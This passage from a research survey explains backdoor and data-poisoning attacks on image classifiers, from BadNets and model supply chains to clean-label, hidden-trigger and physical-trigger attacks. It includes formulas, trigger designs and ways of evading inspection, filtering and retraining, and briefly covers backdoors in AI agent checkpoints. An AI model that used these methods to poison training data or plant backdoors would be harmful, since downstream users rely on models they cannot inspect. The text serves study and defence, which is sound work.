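The strengthening experiment is also the best evidence that these neurons cause the errors. The averages had shown only that the neurons were active when the trigger was present, whereas changing those neurons alone cut accuracy on marked signs in half. The same experiment suggests that they respond to more than the trigger, because accuracy on clean Swedish signs fell by more than 15 points. A neuron of this type outputs zero when its input is below a threshold, and the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe in the journal version scales both the weights and the threshold, so a zero stays zero whatever the factor. If the neurons had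 output zero on clean signs, strengthening them would not have changed accuracy on those signs.

### The model supply chain

The transfer attack matters in practice only if people download models from sources that an attacker can tamper with. Gu and colleagues call the route from the original trainer to the final user the model supply chain. They examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of trained networks that was one of the most popular sources at the time. Anyone could edit the list to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing entry. An attacker could also break into the server that stored the weights, or replace the file during an unencrypted download.

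The usual protection against a swapped file is a hash, a short fingerprint that the publisher computes from the file and the user recomputes after downloading it. By 2019, Gu and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 model pages they checked listed no hash at all. The page for Network in Network, a popular model, listed a hash that did not match the file. They suspect that the model's author had updated the weights but not the hash. None of the 25 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch, which suggests that users were not checking. Keras, another widely used library, had a bug that disabled the check. When Gu and colleagues replaced the correct hash with a row of zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

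BadNets recommended that model repositories adopt digital signatures, as software repositories already had. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would stop an attacker from replacing an honest model with a backdoored one, but they would not stop a dishonest trainer from signing and publishing a backdoored model.

The concern has since spread from image classifiers to AI agents that write and run code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November, warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports planting such backdoors in downloadable models with success rates of up to 96.2%, and notes that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free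 of them. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method that edits fewer than ten neurons and needs no training, though Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

### Clean tests and wrong labels

Gu and colleagues conclude that validation testing cannot detect the attack, because the user's validation images contain no triggers. Strictly, this holds only if the backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on clean images, and it sometimes does, as with the bomb sticker. But a drop of a few points could have many other causes, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. The user could test possible triggers, but even a small image allows far too many patterns to try them all. Methods that look for traces of a backdoor inside the network or in its responses came later.

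The attack is easy to spot in the training set, however, because the stop signs with a yellow square are visibly mislabeled as "speed limit". If 10% of the images are poisoned, the smallest fraction in the digit experiments, a person who checks 50 images at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image.

This does not matter to the attacker in BadNets, who does the training and never has to show the poisoned images to anyone. It becomes a serious weakness when the attacker can only contribute data, because the victim can inspect the images before training on them. To get past that inspection, an attacker has to poison far fewer images or make sure their labels are correct.

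## Blended patterns and eyeglasses: poisoning without control of training

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without doing the training. They added 57 mislabelled photographs to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000. The network trained on this data identified about 90% of faces wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen.

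### An attacker who only supplies photographs

Chen and colleagues imagine a company whose doors open by face recognition. An employee who helps collect the training photographs adds a few so that the system will mistake him for someone with access to more rooms. He doesn't know the network's architecture or weights and has seen none of the other training images. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues used separate sets of photographs for training, making the poison and testing.

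BadNets threatens only users who let someone else train their model. A company that trains its own model is still exposed to the weaker attacker through its data. Cinà and colleagues note that many organisations rely on outside sources because they can't afford to gather and label all their data. The attack also doesn't depend on a particular network, so it may still work if the company trains a different architecture on the same data.

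These attacks still make one strong assumption, that the attacker chooses the labels. An insider on the labelling team can do this, but someone who only posts photographs online can't if the company labels them itself.

### A face, a blended pattern or a pair of glasses

In the strategy that needs the fewest poisoned images, the attacker makes several copies of a photograph of himself, adds slight random noise to each and labels them all with the target's name. This is closer to triggerless poisoning than to a backdoor, because the "trigger" is a whole photograph, which the attacker can't add to pictures of other people.

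The other strategies use a pattern that works on any face. To blend a pattern k into an image x, the attacker takes a weighted average of the two at every pixel:

blended image = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The trigger weight α runs from 0 (no pattern) to 1 (only the pattern). Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 220 in the pattern. With α = 0.2, the blended value is 0.2 × 220 + 0.8 × 100 = 124. With α = 0.02, it is 102.4. Chen and colleagues blended in either a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise.

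Blending alters the whole image, which is hard to do in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore also pasted accessories, either purple sunglasses or black-framed glasses, onto the faces. A variant blends the glasses in faintly for training (α = 0.2) and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. At test time the glasses appear at full strength (α = 1), as they would if a person wore them.

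### Why the pattern can be faint in training

The change at each pixel is α(k − x), which is proportional to α. In the example above, it is 2.4 steps at a weight of 0.02 and 24 steps at 0.2, so a unit that sums weighted pixel values receives ten times as much signal from the stronger pattern. If training has made the network respond to the faint pattern, a stronger one usually pushes it further in the same direction. This is only a rough guide because deep networks are not linear, but it is consistent with the experiments.

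Only the training images need the faint pattern, since the victim is more likely to inspect those. Blending at ratio α changes each pixel by at most 255α steps. At α = 0.02 the limit is 5.1 steps, so the faintest Hello Kitty images were within the 8/255 budget of later papers, although Chen and colleagues set no such budget.

### The face-recognition experiments

The photographs were frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues trained the main network, a nine-layer model called DeepID, from scratch, and it reached 97.83% accuracy on clean data. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than the usual measure.

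Five poisoned copies of one face (0.0008% of the training set) were enough for a 100% success rate in all ten trials. But the test images were the original photograph and 20 noisy copies of it, with each pixel value within 5 steps of the original. The results show that the network memorised the photograph, not that it would misidentify the same person in a new one.

For the blended patterns, the success rate depended heavily on the weight at test time:

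| Pattern and training weight | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at α = 0.1 | Success at α = 0.2 | Success at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 115 (0.02%) | 97.3% | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 1,154 (0.2%) | 95.6% | 94.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 115 (0.02%) | 97.8% | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 1,154 (0.2%) | 97.7% | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100.0% |

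The random pattern needed a much higher weight in training than the cartoon, but Chen and colleagues judged it harder to see. At a weight of 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, while the random pattern was still difficult to notice. This was their own impression, which they did not test on other viewers.

With medium-sized purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time using 57 poisoned images (0.01%), even when the sunglasses were faint in training. Black-framed glasses were much harder to learn when faint. A large pair reached only 7.25% with 57 images, though every pair exceeded 90% with 577 (0.1%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% in every experiment with glasses.

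### Photographs of people wearing the glasses

Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses, each from five angles. To test the attack on one friend, they added to the training set the 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same glasses and up to 180 images with the glasses blended in digitally, so the network was never trained on the face it was tested on.

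The results varied widely from person to person. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for 100% success on two of the friends, but the others stayed below 100% even with 200. With the reading glasses, 80 poisoned images gave at least 20% success for everyone, or one of the five photographs per person. That may be enough for an attacker who can make repeated attempts to get through a door, but it is far less reliable than the digital results. Chen and colleagues also found that this faint-glasses attack needed both real and edited photographs among the poisoned images.

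As a check, they tested the backdoored networks on faces with other glasses. None of these glasses made the networks output the target's name, so the networks had learned something more specific than "a face with glasses".

### Three defences that did not stop it

The simplest defence they tried was counting the photographs under each name, since the poison adds to the target's total. This did not help because the totals already varied widely in the clean data.

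They also averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from this average in Euclidean distance. This removed none of the poisoned images, whether the attacker had used a single face or faint glasses. The method compares pixels and ignores labels, and a photograph of a face in faint glasses is not an unusual picture.

The last defence was to start from a network already trained on clean faces. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, which has 38 layers, and retrained only its final layer on the poisoned data. Some attacks then needed more poisoned images. The faint purple sunglasses took 1,154 to exceed 95% success, whereas 57 had been enough to pass 90% on DeepID. But five images still sufficed for the single-face attack, and 11 gave 99.9% success with the random pattern, so starting from a clean network may have made the random-pattern attack easier. The defence gave no consistent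 protection against real glasses. For one friend in reading glasses, 20 poisoned photographs gave 100% success, which 200 had not achieved on DeepID.

### Scarves, stickers and earrings

The tests with five friends were too small to show which objects make good triggers. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They fine-tuned the last two layers of networks already trained on faces.

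When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on one network, VGG16. The training set had only 428 clean photographs, so a quarter meant about 143 poisoned ones, a number well within the range Chen and colleagues used in their 2017 experiments.

The earrings had an attack success rate of only 69% and lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 92%. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the sunglasses' rate fell to 81%. A face-recognition network relies mostly on the face and makes little use of objects beside it. On another network, DenseNet, the earrings had a success rate of 85%, but clean accuracy was only 63%. They also found that networks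 trained with off-face triggers tend to label clean faces as the target too, so part of that 85% was probably not caused by the earrings.

Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas, and found that the real objects worked about as well as triggers as the pasted ones did. This is a better result for an attacker than the one Chen and colleagues reported in 2017. One likely reason is that Wenger and colleagues tested people whose faces were already in the training set, while Chen and colleagues tested people who were not in it.

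Objects that resemble an ordinary object used as a trigger can also set off the backdoor. More than half of 26 other accessories, including hats and headbands, set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, but only because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. Without those three, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses that Wenger and colleagues tried set it off every time. Eyeglasses in clean photographs may also explain why the wrong glasses never worked in 2017, since a set of 1,283 people probably includes many who wear them.

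Such accidents could alert the owner, and the limited choice of plausible objects helps a defender search for the trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, had the right accessory among their top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### From edited images to cameras

A digital trigger usually has the same size, position and colours in every image, but a real object does not. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing a trigger's size and position on object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. They trained a detector with a patch 50 pixels wide, always in the top left corner. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank the patch to 10 pixels, as it might appear from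 further away. In a related test with patches of 10 to 40 pixels, moving the patch around the whole image cut average success to about 4%.

Liu and colleagues also argue that faint blended triggers are impractical for cameras, because lighting, printing and partial obstruction can erase them. Their trigger is instead a mug, photographed from many angles and pasted into images at many sizes and positions. But their attacker controls the training, as in BadNets, and poisons at least 30% of the images, or about 35,000.

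Printed stickers have similar problems. *BadCLIP++* (2026) found that a BadNets trigger became much less effective in photographs of real objects when the sticker was at an angle or the object was off-centre. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that detectors trained with digital triggers respond poorly to physical ones on traffic signs. But physical triggers on real signs usually worked at least as well as digital ones in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026).

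By September 2026, researchers had extended physical triggers to industrial robots. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the recorded demonstrations from which a robot arm learns a task. The attacker places an object in a part of the workspace that the task doesn't use and alters one segment of the recorded movement so that the task fails. As in the attack by Chen and colleagues, the victim then trains in the usual way on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

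### The wrong name on the photograph

In the 2017 attack, using a faint pattern could hide the trigger, but the wrong label was still visible. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, note that earlier physical attacks had also all relied on wrong labels, and that mislabeled images are especially easy to remove when they all show the same object.

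The small number of poisoned images makes them harder to find. If 57 out of 600,000 are poisoned, a random check of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of including one. But all 57 carry the target's name. A person in this dataset has about 470 photographs on average, so roughly one in nine of the target's pictures would show somebody else. An inspector who looked through them could see that the faces don't match, even without noticing the faint glasses.

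## Label-consistent attacks: keeping the correct label

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found that a backdoor attack can work with correct labels if the attacker makes each base image harder to classify before adding the patch. In their 2019 revision, they call such an attack label-consistent instead of clean-label.

### Finding the mislabelled images

They first measured how easily an owner could find BadNets-style poison. They added 100 patched and mislabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Then they trained a weak classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by the probability it gave to each image's label. The 300 images with the lowest probability included more than 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average. An owner with about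 a thousand trusted images could run this check without knowing anything about the trigger.

Putting the patch only on images that already belong to the target class gets around the check, but it barely worked. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for a very effective backdoor, but with correct labels, even 1,250 images (2.5% of the training set, or a quarter of the target class) took the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

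### Why a correct label leaves the patch unused

A model with a single output makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose it computes the probability that a picture shows a bird as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = a + w·m

Here a is the evidence from the picture itself, m is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the weight on the patch, which starts at zero. For an image labelled "bird", the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to w is

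∂L/∂w = −(1 − p)·m

Each training step therefore raises w in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − p. A patched photograph of a bird, labelled "bird", that the model already gets right with p = 0.99 has an error of 0.01. A patched photograph of a truck, labelled "bird", with p = 0.01 has an error of 0.99, so it raises w 99 times as much.

The two images also differ in how far they can raise w. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a score of about 4.6, and 0.01 to about −4.6. The model already fits the bird at w = 0, but w has to rise to 9.2 for it to fit the truck equally well. At test time, the model calls a new truck with the patch a bird only if w is above 4.6, and only the mislabelled image raises w that far.

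A real network learns the patch and the bird's features at the same time. Early in training, even a correctly labelled image has a large error, so the patch gains some weight before the other features take over. But the general point holds for the usual loss functions. As Turner and colleagues note, gradient steps give more weight to inputs the model gets wrong.

### Making the base image hard to classify

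An attacker who can't change the label can still lower *a* by altering the photograph until its features are weak evidence of a bird, or even evidence of another class. The picture must still look like a bird to a person. Turner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

One uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The attacker searches for the latent vectors z₁ and z₂ that best reproduce the base image and an image of another class, then moves part of the way from one to the other:

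x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

At τ = 0, the result is the generator's best copy of the base image. (The printed formula swaps the two weights, but the paper's pictures and results match the version given here.) With deer as the target class, values of τ below 0.2 did no better than the patch alone. Turner and colleagues chose 0.2 because the images usually stayed plausible up to that value.

The other way is a bounded adversarial perturbation:

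x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y; θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the weights of a surrogate model, y is the correct label, and the norm is either the Euclidean norm or the infinity norm. The attacker wants this adversarial example to mislead the victim's model during training, not at test time, and relies on the perturbation computed on the surrogate also working on the victim's model. The attacker adds the patch after perturbing the image.

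For most experiments, Turner and colleagues chose a Euclidean limit of 300 on the 0–255 scale. A pattern of that length could change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.4 steps. These are the main results for both this perturbation and stronger ones:

| Limit on the perturbation | Patch in training | Flips and crops | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean 300 | full contrast | no | 75 (0.15%) | above 50% for half the classes |
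| Euclidean 600 or 1,200, or infinity norm 16 or 32 | full contrast | no | 75 (0.15%) | above 70% (aeroplane) |
| Euclidean 300 | 32 steps, one corner | yes | 20 to 5,000 (0.04% to 10%) | near zero for almost all classes |
| Euclidean 300 | 32 steps, four corners | yes | 300 or more (0.6%) | above 80% (frog) |

Stronger perturbations made the attack more effective but could make the label look wrong. At 600 in the L2 norm or 16 in the infinity norm, a few images appeared to belong to another class. At 1,200 in the L2 norm or 32 in the infinity norm, the distortion was obvious.

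Adversarial perturbation worked better than interpolation, especially when the perturbation limit was large. Turner and colleagues suggest that interpolated images are blurry and contain little evidence for any class, so the model can fit them with only a weak response to the patch. In the single-output model, a blurry bird has a near 0, so w needs to reach only 4.6 to fit it at 0.99. A new truck with the patch then gets a score of 0, or a 0.5 probability of being a bird. A perturbed bird whose features point to another class can have a = −4.6, so w must reach 9.2 to fit it at 0.99. The model then gives the truck with the patch a 0.99 probability of being a bird.

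An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Adding a little noise to the base images made the attack more effective, but adding a lot made it much less effective, presumably because the heavy noise removed the evidence that the patch has to overcome.

They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned images during training. With the patch, the loss was similar to that of clean images and often lower, but without it the loss stayed high to the end. The network relied on the patch, although it could in principle have learned to recognise the perturbed images from their remaining features.

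The attacker doesn't need the victim's network or dataset. Turner and colleagues computed perturbations using a different type of network trained on CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but still clearly better than the patch alone. The attacker also doesn't have to evade the filter. When Turner and colleagues ran the filter on a training set with 300 of their perturbed images, one was among the 20 most suspicious, and its label looked correct.

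### Choosing hard images

Some photographs are hard to classify without any help. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied an attacker who supplies all the images of one class and sees none of the others. The attacker runs the images through a network that someone else has already trained and measures how far each lies, in that network's internal representation, from its nearest neighbours in the class. The most isolated images get the patch. On CIFAR-10, with a BadNets patch and a ResNet-18 victim, the success rates were:

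| Choice of images | 250 images (0.5%) | 500 images (1%) | 1,000 images (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.8% | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Most isolated | 90.0% | 92.1% | 99.3% |

The bottom row uses a network trained on labelled images, but one trained without labels did almost as well. The top row shows that a patch on ordinary, correctly labelled images can be more effective than it was in 2018, so how much hard images help depends on the set-up.

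Other measures of difficulty require a model trained on all the classes. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* lists three: the loss on an image, the size of its gradient, and how often the model misclassifies it during training after getting it right. *Silent Killer* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a full-image trigger. It reports that a universal adversarial perturbation gave very uneven results as a clean-label trigger, and attributes this to some images' own features being easier to learn than others'. To address this, it optimises the poisoned images so that the model relies mainly on the trigger.

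### A fainter patch in four corners

A high-contrast patch looks out of place even when the label is correct, so Turner and colleagues also tested fainter patches of 16, 32 and 64 steps. With dogs as the target class, none of these worked with 75 poisoned images, but all worked with 300 or more. At 300 images, the attack succeeded more often as the patch's contrast rose from 16 to 64 steps, then about equally often up to full contrast.

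Data augmentation was a bigger obstacle. Many model owners train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images. A flip moves the patch to the opposite corner, and a crop can cut it off. With a single patch, the attack almost always failed. Turner and colleagues put a mirrored copy in each corner, so that a flip leaves the pattern unchanged and a crop leaves at least one copy visible.

With four patches, augmentation increased the attack's success rate. The researchers suspect that the extra variety makes the pictures harder to learn and the patch more useful by comparison. Without augmentation, four patches did about as well as one, so covering more pixels doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

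In the final version, the training images contain four faint patches of 16 steps, and the attacker can use full contrast at test time. Wherever the faint patches succeeded on more than 20% of test images, full contrast raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Chen and colleagues had also combined faint training images with strong test images in 2017, but with wrong labels.

### The objection that the patch is still there

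Souri and colleagues object that the patches are clearly visible even when partly transparent, and that the attack fails once the patches are transparent enough to go unnoticed. In their comparison at a budget of 16/255, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1%), the attack's success rate was 2.8% to 4.7% on three networks.

This seems to contradict the 2019 results, where patches of 16 steps worked with 300 images. One likely reason is that Souri and colleagues used the stricter joint limit on the perturbation and the patch. The number of patches may matter too. The attack scored only 1% in the from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which uses a single patch and trains with flips and crops, a combination that had already failed in 2018.

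The attack's success also depends on the strength of the patch at test time. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, held the trigger to 16/255 in training and at test time. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 23% of test images, compared with 96% under its original conditions. The 23% includes test images of the target class, which account for about ten points; without them, the rate is closer to 14%. Even if the attack rarely succeeds with a faint trigger, the model can still contain a backdoor that responds to a stronger one.

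These results answer only part of the objection. Turner and colleagues judged for themselves that the final images looked benign and did not test this on other viewers. The 300 poisoned images are also 6% of the target class, so someone who looked through 50 pictures of birds would see about three with the same marks in all four corners. This repetition makes the marks easier to notice.

### Error bounds for clean-label backdoors

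Yu and colleagues also asked what theory can guarantee about such attacks. Let α be the poisoned share of the target class and N the size of the training set. For clean test images, they prove that, with high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + a term that shrinks like 1/√N

The training error is the share of the poisoned training set that the network gets wrong. The proof works because the images the attacker leaves alone are still a fair sample of clean data. With 300 of 5,000 images poisoned, α is 0.06 and the factor is about 4.1. The factor grows without limit as α approaches 1. This fits the results of Turner and colleagues, whose attacks had no apparent effect on clean accuracy until they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied entirely on the patch and misclassified the whole class when the patch was absent.

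The attack's success on triggered images is harder to guarantee. A clean-label training set contains no triggered trucks, so a network can fit it perfectly and still classify a triggered truck as a truck. Yu and colleagues therefore need conditions on the trigger. In simplified form, their bound is

share of triggered images that don't get the target label ≤ λ · O(training loss/α + κ + τ + (λ − 1)/λ)

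plus terms that usually shrink as N grows. The symbols describe the trigger:

- κ is the average probability that a cleanly trained network gives to the correct label when the trigger is on a target-class image. It is small if the trigger makes those images hard to classify.
- λ measures how much the trigger differs between the target class and the others. It equals 1 if every image gets the same pattern.
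- τ is small if whatever the poison added to the network responds to the trigger in the same way with or without a picture behind it. (This τ has nothing to do with the interpolation above.) A pattern simple enough for a linear classifier to detect helps to meet this condition.

The condition on κ closely resembles the 2018 idea of hard base images. But the bound doesn't directly cover that attack, because it assumes the attacker makes the same kind of change in training and at test time, while Turner and colleagues perturb only the training images.

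Yu and colleagues built a trigger to meet all three conditions, with adversarial noise over most of the image and an easily learned pattern in the upper left corner. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, it succeeded on 93% of test images, while adversarial noise alone reached 22% and the easily learned kind of pattern alone 30%. The conditions are sufficient but don't all seem necessary, since adversarial noise alone reached about 80% at 32/255 even though it varies greatly between images. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so nobody can use it to predict a success rate.

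### A trigger in the latent space of Stable Diffusion

Xiang and colleagues applied this theory in 2026 to owners who enlarge a small dataset with an image generator. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers (its latent), mixes in random noise, removes the noise over many steps and decodes the result. In 2018 the latent space served only to make the base image harder, and the patch was a separate step. Xiang and colleagues put the trigger itself into the latent z:

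z′ = (1 + u)z + b

The attacker uses the same values u and b for every image, optimising them until a surrogate model gives the target label to images of any class. The attacker then applies them only while generating new images of the target class, so the labels stay correct. The attacker changes z to z′ partway through the noise removal, and the remaining steps help to hide the change. An infinity-norm limit keeps every entry of z′ close to the corresponding entry of z.

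In one test, the owner had 100 CIFAR-10 images per class and generated four more from each. The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class, or about 100 of the 5,000 training images (2%), and the attack succeeded on 98.3% of triggered test images. Its success rate averaged 71.7% across six datasets, with a low of 39.9% on a set of 196 car models. The 2019 attack averaged 2.4% on the original images and 1.8% with generated ones. However, 20% of a class in the small CIFAR-10 set without generated images is only 20 images, and the 2019 attack had done little better than a plain patch with that many in 2018.

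The evidence that the trigger is invisible is unusually good. Twenty people looked at groups of five images and tried to pick out the poisoned one. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from the poison. The optimisation pushes images of every class towards the target label on a surrogate, so a clean model might also misclassify some of them. The paper doesn't report the trigger's success rate on a clean model. The theory doesn't fully explain the results either. Xiang and colleagues argue that older attacks do badly on generated images because κ is higher there. On their ten-class ImageNet set, κ was 0.33 for an older attack on natural images and 0.38 for their own attack on generated ones. By that measure their attack should have done worse, but it reached 72.4%, compared with 40.9% for the best older attack.

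*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attacker who intervenes earlier, by tampering with the image generator. The generator still produces pictures that match the user's prompts, but those of the target class contain a hidden trigger. A dataset owner who uses these pictures to train a classifier poisons the dataset without any further action by the attacker.

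## Hidden-trigger attacks: keeping the patch out of the training data

The label-consistent attack leaves the same marks in every poisoned image, so someone who looks through the target class can notice them. A hidden-trigger attack avoids this by making only faint changes to the training images and saving the patch for test time. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack of 2019 works when the victim retrains only the last part of a network that the attacker also has, and Sleeper Agent, from 2021, works when the victim trains from scratch.

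### Feature collision

The 2019 attack adapts feature collision, a method that uses no trigger. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and the last layer multiplies these by weights to get a score for each class. Two images can look quite different and still have nearly the same features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a model misclassify one particular photograph, u. The attacker takes a base image b from the target class and searches for a poisoned image z that minimises

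‖f(z) − f(u)‖² + β‖z − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of z towards those of the photograph, and the second keeps z looking like b. Anyone who labels z gives it b's label, which is correct. During training, the last layer has to place z on the target class's side of the decision boundary. The photograph has almost the same features, so it ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only the last layer. One poisoned image among 1,801 (0.06%) was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and it rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. As they point out, this set-up was easy to attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

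### Matching a patched image

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the single photograph with images of the source class that have a patch pasted on. Let s be a source image and T(s) the same image with the patch. The attacker solves

minimise over z:  ‖f(z) − f(T(s))‖²,  subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε

The poisoned image z looks like the base image b from the target class, but its features resemble those of a patched source image T(s), which the attacker never releases.

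A poisoned image made from a single T(s) might only make the model misclassify that source image, with the patch in that position. To make the attack work on new images and positions, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. In each round they draw random source images, paste the patch at random places and pair each poisoned image with the patched image whose features are nearest. They then take one gradient step to bring the features in each pair closer, and clip the changes to the poisoned images so they stay within the budget.

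If the victim keeps f fixed and retrains only the last layer, it is easy to see why this works. With two classes, the last layer computes a score w·f(x) + c and chooses the target class if the score is positive. The scores of the poisoned image and the patched source image can differ by at most

‖w‖ · ‖f(T(s)) − f(z)‖

The attacker has made the second factor small, so if training gives z a clearly positive score, T(s) will usually have one too. Clean source images keep negative scores because they are in the training set with their own label, so the boundary has to pass between source images with the patch and those without it. Saha and colleagues saw this shift when they plotted the features of one pair of classes. Most patched source images were on the source side of the boundary before the attack, and some had moved to the target side afterwards.

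### Results with a frozen network

In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues used ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, on 800 images of each class and 100 poisoned images (5.9% of the training set). The patch was a 30 by 30 pixel random pattern of colours in a 224 by 224 image, and the budget was 16/255.

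The poisoned model classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly, compared with 99.3% for a clean model. It classified 43.7% of source images correctly when they carried the patch in a random position. There were only two classes, so the other 56.3% were assigned to the target class, which makes 56.3% the attack success rate. The clean model classified 98.7% of the patched source images correctly, so the patch alone caused almost none of these errors.

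The attack did about as well as BadNets, which used the same patches openly and with wrong labels:

| Poisoned images | Hidden trigger, success | BadNets, success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (3.0%) | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 (5.9%) | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 (11.1%) | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 (20.0%) | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The attack works because the last layer receives only features, and the features of a hidden-trigger image are close to those of a patched source image. Training the last layer on these images is therefore almost the same as training it on BadNets data, where patched source images carry the target label. The label matches the visible picture but not the features, so a person inspecting the image would not see the mismatch.

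Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the success rate only from 54.0% to 57.8%, probably because small changes are enough to move an image's features a long way when the attacker can calculate with the exact network. Patch size mattered much more. Success rose from 37.0% with a 15-pixel patch to 88.2% with a 60-pixel one, though a patch that large can also cover the object.

The attack was weaker against models with more classes. With 400 poisoned images and a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, 36% of patched source images received the target label. That rose to 63% with 1,000 poisoned images. In a 20-class model, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of images from one chosen source class but on only 30.7% when the patch was supposed to work on every class. Patched images from many classes have very different features, and a limited number of poisoned images can't match them all.

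### Why the features have to stay fixed

The attacker computes z for one particular f, so the features of z in another network may not match those of any patched source image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model. For other cases, it proposes optimising the poison against several networks at once.

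Knowing the starting network isn't enough if the victim then changes it. Shafahi and colleagues took a trained network that the attacker knew and retrained all its layers with one poisoned image in the training data. The early layers changed so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the features of the photograph it was made to match stayed where they were. The decision boundary hardly moved. Training lowers the loss on the poisoned image, and when all the weights can change, the simplest way to do that may be to correct the flaw that gave it features like the photograph's.

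In one such test, 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the photograph at 30% opacity, still achieved a success rate of about 60%. But this blending puts the photograph back into the training data, just as blending in a faint patch would put back the trigger.

Saha and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem when they matched features from an earlier layer of AlexNet. The attack succeeded on 49.6% of patched images when the victim retrained only the last layer, and on 35.4% when the victim retrained the last three layers from random weights. In both cases, the convolutional layers that the attacker had used to match features stayed frozen.

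When the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the features the attacker matched no longer exist. Souri and colleagues tested the 2019 attack this way on CIFAR-10 and got success rates of 3.5% to 5.0% on three networks. They also say the attack works only on hand-selected pairs of classes, but in the original results random pairs did about as well as hand-picked ones (56.3% and 57.2%).

### Matching gradients instead of features

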